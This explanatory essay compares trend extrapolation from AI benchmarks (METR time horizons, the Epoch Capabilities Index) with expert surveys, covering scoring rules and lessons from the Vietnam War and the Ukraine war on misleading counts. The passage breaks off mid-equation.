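# Combining benchmark trends with expert judgement in forecasting AI capability and adoption

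## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and how much people will use them. Officials use these estimates to set policy, investors to allocate capital, and laboratories to plan research. Part of the evidence is numerical indicators recorded by a stated rule, such as test scores, a company's revenue, or the share of firms using AI. The rest is judgement on matters that no such rule covers, such as whether nurses will trust a program that reads scans or whether a parliament will let a hospital rely on it.

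Forecasters often treat three questions as one: what score a system will reach on a test, whether it will do the work that the test stands for, and whether anyone will use it for that work. The answers can differ for the same system. In the results table of *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic reports that its model of that name scored 74.2% with software tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the model and five others on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none of the six met the standard set for an employee.

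Adoption is separate from capability and can run ahead of it or lag behind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps without supervision) finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, yet the company's median researcher was already using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. Adoption lagged behind capability for GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI security model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI then restricted it to approved customers.

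A capability forecast concerns what AI systems will be able to do, both on benchmarks and in practical work. An adoption forecast concerns how many people will use them, which people, and for what. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. (Language models drafted most of the prose of this RAND review, and its human authors checked it.) They argue that much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting different targets. But people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definitions still reach very different conclusions.

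### Benchmarks and the measures built on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Two examples are Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which tests systems on the kind of projects that freelancers do for pay. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, far below its score on Humanity's Last Exam. Both scores are proxies for things nobody can measure directly, such as general scholarship or usefulness to an employer. How well a score reflects these depends on the tasks and on whether developers have tuned their systems to those tasks.

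Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores approach the maximum and no longer distinguish between systems. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, so later models can gain less than eleven points there, however much better they are. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading benchmark usually lasts two years or less. Scores that level off near 100% are therefore not evidence that progress has stopped, and a forecaster who wants a long series needs a measure that stays useful for longer than individual tests do.

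The time horizon is one such measure. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each system, relating the chance of success to that human time. With t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success can be written

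P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h this gives one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, so a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. These hours measure how long the task takes a human. A system with a three-hour horizon may finish the task in minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long the system can run.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. That figure is less precise than it looks. In January, 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; it estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without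 assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since changed the test. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. One exercise asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasters should be wary of joining time horizons from before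 and after the change into one trend line.

Epoch AI instead builds a long series by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI describes the method, each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve linking the index to the expected score, and the statistical fit infers how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them. This puts old, easy tests and new, hard ones on one scale. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models would correspond to about four doublings. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index to new data, and if a developer optimises for the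 component benchmarks, its models will look more capable than they are. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, and both are among the six models that fell short of Hong's employee standard.

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to an indicator's past values and extends it to forecast future ones. Someone has to choose the indicator and the curve, but the method doesn't require an opinion about what AI is or who wants it.

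### Expert judgement in practice

The simplest way to collect expert judgement is to survey many specialists once. Katja Grace and colleagues did this with AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They interpret the second question as covering economic deployment as well as capability. The 69-year gap should not be read entirely as the expected wait for adoption, because the questions were also worded differently, and framing alone can move answers under a single definition by ten to fifteen years. The median date for the first question was also 13 years earlier than in a survey held only one year before.

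A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the answers reflects a change of mind rather than a change of respondents. The best-known example on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and members of the public answer as a comparison group. Superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, rather than for technical knowledge of AI.

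LEAP asks questions that can be settled later. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the year this would happen if it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050.

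The median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition newspapers tend to omit. The median probability of arrival before 2100 is 80%, so the chance that the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI has arrived is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different panellists. Experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, or about 60% after including the chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. The date by which AGI is as likely as not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

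Other LEAP questions directly concern countable indicators. Panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR posted the Mythos Preview result while the survey was still open, so late respondents may have seen it.

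Pooling means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one by a stated rule, commonly by taking the median, as LEAP does. A judgemental adjustment is a person's change to a forecast produced by a formula. For example, an analyst might extend a trend to 2028, think of an electricity shortage that the trend doesn't account for, and move the forecast date a year later.

Much of what the public hears comes from single analysts rather than surveys or panels. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several such forecasts in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems would rapidly speed up their own improvement. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam looked at records of work inside OpenAI and Google and came to nearly the opposite view.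 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can manage in real research, and by a growing margin.

An individual analyst can develop an argument much further than a survey form allows, but often states the conclusion without a number. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, nobody will be able to tell how wrong he was, because "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%.

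### Buy-in, willingness and political will

Adoption forecasts depend on decisions by people, and three kinds of decision matter most.

Organisational buy-in is the willingness of an organisation's leaders and staff to change how they work to use a technology. For example, a dental practice might buy a program that writes up patients' notes. If the dentists keep typing their own notes because they do not want to check the program's, the practice lacks buy-in, but sales figures would still include it as an adopter.

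Willingness to deploy is how ready those who control a system are to put it into use, given its risks and costs. A supermarket may own a machine that can check customers' ages but leave it switched off, because one wrongful sale of alcohol would cost more than paying a cashier for a year. Developers make such decisions too, as OpenAI did when it restricted GPT-6 Cyber.

Political will is a government's readiness to permit, fund, require or stop a use, and to accept the losses that result. A town council may have the power to license driverless taxis and good evidence that they are safe, and still refuse because it fears opposition from taxi drivers at the next election. Readiness to accept such losses distinguishes political will from approval in principle. In November 2026, as Mother Jones reported, requirements for independent audits of AI developers were taking shape through state laws,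 agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress, while outside evaluators still had access only at the companies' discretion. In that situation, many politicians can favour audits without yet having accepted any loss to bring them about.

### How to score a probability forecast

A forecast that gives an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong if the event does not happen, so probability forecasts can only be judged over many events. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance occurred, and likewise for every other probability. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

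The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell one case from another. For each question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result; the score is the average over all questions. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to something that happened, and 30% and 60% to two things that did not:

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.16.

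Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same version. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 95% for an event that does not happen scores 0.90, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes, without exaggerating or hedging.

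The score can be calculated only for a yes-or-no question whose answer is known. A forecast of a quantity has to be turned into a question such as "will the 80% horizon exceed four hours by 31 December 2026?", and a forecast of AGI in 2050 cannot be scored for decades. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Because the evidence is of such mixed quality, forecasters disagree about what to rely on. Some follow the measured trends, which are public and leave less room for wishful thinking. Others, drawing on the history of war and public policy, object that officials have often watched a number improve while the thing they cared about did not. A third group argues that adoption depends on buy-in, willingness to deploy and political will, and that forecasters should judge these directly instead of waiting for them to show up in an indicator.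 The dispute comes down to four questions: whether benchmark gains carry over to real work, whether judgement improves on a formula, whether trends or expert panels have predicted recent AI progress more accurately, and whether anyone can judge willingness and political will in advance.

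## The case for following measured trends

People who favor following trends start a forecast by extending past measurements, and depart from the trend only for a stated reason. Epoch AI and METR supply most of the measurements, and forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, turn them into dated predictions. Supporters of this approach accept that a trend can break, but they think anyone who expects AI progress to stall or leap next year should say what will cause the change and how large it will be. Without such an account, the best guess for next year is this year's value plus the usual growth.

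### From test results to a forecast

The time horizon illustrates the whole procedure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Where several people finished a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

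Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits the logistic curve described earlier by choosing the horizon h and the steepness β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

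The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

H_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

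The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the points lie close to a straight line. That line corresponds to

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time. Between GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better.

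Suppose a forecaster in May 2026 wanted to predict the 80% horizon for January 2027, eight months later, starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. The forecast would be 3.1 × 2^(8/4) = 12.4 hours if horizons double every four months, or 3.1 × 2^(8/7) ≈ 6.8 hours if they double every seven. METR's November suite has different tasks, so a horizon measured on it would not directly show which forecast was right.

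The formula also gives the waiting time until a chosen horizon H: t = d × log₂(H/H0). Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the starting level shifts the date fairly little. If METR's horizon estimates were ten times too long, AI systems would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than the chart implies, a delay of 23 months at a seven-month doubling time. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that, even with a tenfold error, within a decade AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. They also trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with easy tasks raises every model's horizon together and barely changes the growth rate.

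### One scale for many benchmarks

Timing people is slow and expensive. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the ECI, which needs only ordinary benchmark scores. They assume that the score s of model m on benchmark b follows

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the sharpness with which scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

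C and D can't be observed directly, so they are estimated by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium test and 10% on a hard one. If α = 1 for all three tests, the medium test is 3.0 units harder than the easy one, and the hard test is 3.6 units harder than the medium one. Model A never took the hard test, but the equation predicts it would score about 1%.

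The zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, and Epoch AI rescales the result for its published index.

The capability estimates use neither release dates nor computing power, yet those for the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation. Under that relationship, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months. Extending the capability trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

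The same equation explains why raw percentages mislead. It can be rearranged as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D).

The left side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On a given benchmark, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds, but not in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12%, also two points, adds only 0.20.

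The choice of scale matters a great deal for extrapolation. If the best score on a benchmark rose from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year expects 14% after five more years. One who adds 0.71 to the log-odds each year expects 60%. The first forecaster would probably call the second reckless, but both extended a straight line through the same two data points, one in percentage points and the other in log-odds.

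Log-odds also magnify noise near the ends of the scale. On a test of 50 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is one extra right answer. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing scores about 25%, so the forecaster has to allow for guessing before taking log-odds.

### Why start from the line?

METR and Epoch AI publish their analysis code, so anyone can refit the curve and get a different answer, as Fithian did. Publication does not prevent mistakes, but it lets people find them and work out their size. In March 2026 METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its success curves too shallow, and METR (2026) reported that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size would be very hard to find in an expert's impression of progress, which is private.

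Anyone can also test a trend on the past by hiding the recent data, extending the line from the earlier data and comparing it with what happened. Ho and colleagues did this with a cutoff at the start of September 2024, a deliberately difficult choice because it fell just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line was slightly too low over the following year, a small error for a forecast that contained no information about a major change in how developers build models.

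A formula is also unaffected by the forecaster's mood. If the data are the same, it gives the same answer the week after a disappointing product launch as the week before. By contrast, the forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers described earlier moved by 13 years between one round and the next. Some of that movement may have been a sensible response to new systems, but the surveys don't show how much. The preference for fixed rules is much older than AI forecasting and draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared formulas with the judgement of clinicians.

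Supporters of following measured trends can also point to the inputs that drive them. Sarma and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the field's methods, accept that some inputs have predictive value. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held fairly consistently. While those inputs keep growing, continued progress is a reasonable default. A forecaster who expects computing power to grow more slowly can estimate the slowdown and adjust the trend line to match.

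Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that starts from a measured trend and adjusts it. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's chart was about five hours. Growth at the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress seemed possibly faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Readers can see both the trend and the adjustment, so they can debate whether four or five extra hours was enough.

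### Judgement inside the line

Cotra's starting growth rate was itself a choice. On the suite METR was then using, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, the same five hours would grow to about 47 hours by the end of 2026, above her 80th percentile. A forecaster who fitted the trend from 2024 onward could have published that number as a plain extrapolation, with no visible adjustment.

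METR moved to a larger task suite later that month, and its table of doubling times shows how much the estimate depends on which model the fit starts with. The last two columns below are calculated from those doubling times.

| Models included since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 3.1 hours after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 7 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 11 hours |
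| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 21 hours |

The last column applies the growth rate of the 50% horizon to an 80% horizon. That seems fair, since Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times for the two, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. All three rates predate the March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer.

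No statistical rule determines which row to use. A late start excludes models built with methods that developers have since abandoned, but it also leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models. The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason for caution about late starts. METR's table lists the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, so a line that begins with the models of 2023 starts inside that stretch. Some of the line's steepness may come from crossing it, and the longer tasks ahead have no similar easy stretch.

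The choice of success rate has little effect on the slope of the trend but shifts the forecast dates. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, or about 16 months at a seven-month doubling time. A forecast of when AI will manage week-long projects therefore needs to specify how often it must succeed.

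Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted success curve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The failures on short tasks had made the logistic curve slope gently, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% horizon. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

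The selection of tasks matters at least as much. When METR expanded its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two suites shared most of their tasks. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which it did unusually well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

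The ECI has a similar weakness. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, that benchmark would count about twice as heavily in the fit, even though the split adds no new information. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on one involving images.

A trend line is still less subjective than a hunch, because the alternatives are finite and a careful forecaster can publish the result under each. But 7 to 21 hours is a wide range for the same model eight months ahead, and a chart with a single line does not show it.

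### Breaks and exhausted tests

The obvious objection is that trends break. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Kwa and colleagues suggest that future breaks could come from better training for multi-step work or AI systems that automate AI research, either of which could speed up the trend, or from slower growth in computing power, which could slow it.

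The trend may already be breaking again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that explanation.

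A trend fitted to released models may lag behind what laboratories already have, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. This weakens the argument for valuing trends because they are public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

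Defenders of trends can answer that a break in the trend causes limited error in a short forecast. If a forecaster assumes a seven-month doubling time and the true one has fallen to four months, her forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and more than 14 after three. The remedy is to forecast over short periods, refit often, and treat a three-year extrapolation as much less reliable than a one-year one.

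Refitting a trend line often produces false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. This is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on those who claim a trend has changed, as trend-followers do, since a forecaster who switched to a new line at every apparent break would often be reacting to noise. That burden of proof also means trend-followers will sometimes keep the old line for too long.

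A different criticism, from Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people and used unrealistic tasks. The choice of people does matter. On a set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. But if the sample is too slow by the same factor on every task, all horizons are too long by that factor and the doubling time does not change.

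A bias that varies with task length is more serious. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software, using annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same year. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs take, which would have made the early models look weaker and the growth look faster. METR's suite could have a similar bias among its longest tasks, where most of the task lengths are estimates.

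The suite also has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest in the suite. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. He was right about that measurement, because the interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. The suite could barely be used to locate the frontier, let alone to tell whether progress was speeding up. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

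Measurements made before models exhausted a test suite remain valid, and METR has since added longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that, on these tasks, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work is a separate dispute, and Naam sees a widening gap between the two. The ECI can outlast any single benchmark because Epoch AI can keep adding harder ones, but its difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. Few models score well on a new benchmark at first, so the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty until stronger models have taken it.

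## The case against relying on counts: studies of war and policy

Forecasters who rely on trends mostly argue about how to fit the line. Analysts of war raise a more basic concern, that the measured quantity may have little to do with what the forecaster wants to know. Armies count troops, tanks, attacks and enemy dead because they can, but they want to know who will win. After a war ends, historians can compare the counts with the outcome.

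### Body counts

In Vietnam, the United States made its first systematic attempt to measure progress against an insurgency. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961 after using statistical methods to help revive the Ford Motor Company, led the effort. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history written for the research organisation CNA, describes how he and a group of young analysts built the assessment system almost from nothing. Senior officers objected that the system ignored their experience.

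In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which meant killing Viet Cong fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. Until 1968 the main measure of progress was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Analysts at headquarters added up the reports and looked for a "crossover point" where deaths overtook recruitment.

The net change in enemy strength is the difference between two large numbers, so a moderate error in either can reverse its sign. Suppose 2,000 enemy fighters die in a month and 2,500 join, so the enemy grows by 500. If units inflate their counts of the dead by half, they report 3,000, and analysts at headquarters conclude that the enemy is shrinking by 500 a month.

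Units had reason to inflate their body counts because their superiors wanted progress towards the crossover point, and officers reported what they wanted. Other units could not confirm how many people they had killed, and some counted civilians. The army's later counterinsurgency manual, which *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014) quotes, adds that a body count means little unless the army knows how many fighters there were to begin with. The count also does not show whom the villagers blamed for the damage.

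Mushen and Schroden think inaccurate counts were a lesser problem than the attrition strategy itself. In their view that strategy was wrong for a counterinsurgency, so even a perfect count would have measured progress towards the wrong goal. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's analysis of the war, mostly blamed poor data and poor analysis and still believed in the method. Better counting would address the problems Thayer identified, but it would not have helped if the strategy was mistaken.

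### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, measured who controlled the countryside, which was closer to what the war was about. Each month, American advisers in every district worked with local officials to grade 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets, which are settlements smaller than villages. The advisers graded each hamlet on 18 indicators, three for each of six broad factors.

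An A rating meant that enemy forces had very probably stayed out of the hamlet that month, that government security was adequate day and night, and that the Viet Cong collected no taxes there. In a C hamlet, the government's hamlet chief was usually there only in daylight. In an E hamlet, the Viet Cong were the main authority day and night. Advisers used V for hamlets under complete Viet Cong control, which government forces did not visit.

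Analysts then converted the grades to numbers and averaged them into one overall pacification figure for the most senior officials. This averaging loses information twice, first across indicators and then across hamlets. Suppose A counts as 5 and E as 1. A hamlet with As on half its indicators and Es on the other half averages 3, the same as a hamlet with all Cs, even though the first might have a busy market and a good clinic while guerrillas run it at night. Similarly, a district split evenly between A and E hamlets gets the same score as one made up entirely of C hamlets, though a commander would need a different plan for each district.

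The system's managers knew some of its weaknesses. In 1969 they reduced the advisers' discretion by asking them factual questions, such as whether the Viet Cong's most likely targets slept at home at night. This question was useful because people who fear assassination sleep elsewhere, whatever they tell an American officer. But Robert Komer, who first ran the pacification programme, admitted that the data gave only indirect evidence of what rural people thought of either side.

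CNA describes the Vietnam assessments as a whole as "highly unreliable" and says that policymakers had lost all faith in them by the end of the war. Thayer judged the hamlet grades more favourably because separate reporting systems agreed with them. Bithorn, an army major who wanted a similar system for Afghanistan, cites strong correlations between a hamlet's security grade and the Viet Cong's ability to tax and recruit there. The correlation with taxation is weak evidence because taxation was one of the criteria for the grade, but the correlation with recruitment is more persuasive. The grades probably tracked control reasonably well in many places, but combining them into a single national figure lost most of the useful information.

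### Connable's alternative

Ben Connable extended this criticism in *Embracing the Fog of War*, a 2012 study for the research organisation RAND that compared Vietnam with Afghanistan. According to a review of the same title in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that analysts chose the wrong things to count, the numbers were inaccurate and inconsistent, and officials misread the totals. He mainly argues that counterinsurgency is a set of local contests, so a headquarters that pools the data from all of them will misunderstand most of them.

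The reviewer gives his own example, in which roadside bombs increase in two hamlets. In one, a retreating enemy is making a last effort, and in the other, insurgents are moving in. The change in security in hamlet i can be written as bᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the increase in bombs and bᵢ is the change in security that each additional bomb indicates there. If b is positive in one hamlet and negative in the other, the total x₁ + x₂ does not show whether security improved overall, even if patrols counted every bomb correctly.

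Between 2009 and 2012, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan publicised the number of attacks that insurgents started, which had fallen in Helmand province during the American surge. Bithorn, drawing on work by the analyst Anthony Cordesman, argues that the insurgents had stopped launching attacks they expected to lose and were putting their effort into intimidation, political influence and a few conspicuous attacks. The falling count could therefore have meant either that the insurgents were beaten or that they were waiting.

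Connable proposed replacing the central count with what he called contextual assessment. Each battalion commander would write an account of the local situation, using whatever numbers matter there and explaining what they mean. The headquarters above would add its own account and pass both up. An official in the capital who doubted the summary could then read the reports beneath it.

Contextual assessment addresses pooling, Connable's main target, by keeping the local meaning of the numbers, but it makes districts hard to compare with each other or with their own past. It also does nothing to reduce the incentive to please superiors. An officer who inflates a body count can just as easily write an optimistic paragraph, which an inspector will find harder to disprove.

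### Ukraine in 2022

Counts may also mislead in conventional wars, where armies fight with tanks and aircraft over territory and counts ought to work better than in counterinsurgency. Three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, said computer models would have predicted a rout of Ukrainian forces within three or four days. *Why the Ukraine War Caught Europe by Surprise* (Datawar, 2022) reports the remark and adds that Berger blamed a narrow focus on weapons at the expense of morale.

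In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue that experts grossly overestimated Russia and were far too certain about it. They examined 181 publications from 26 think tanks and found that most of the analysis came from ten to twenty people, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024). NIPP, a US security policy institute, published long excerpts from the report, including a foreword by the historian Hew Strachan. The figures in circulation before the war, which Strachan sets out, gave Russia 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160.

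A classic model of combat shows how such ratios breed certainty. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. With A and B for the sizes of the two armies, and a and b for the effectiveness of one soldier on each side,

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

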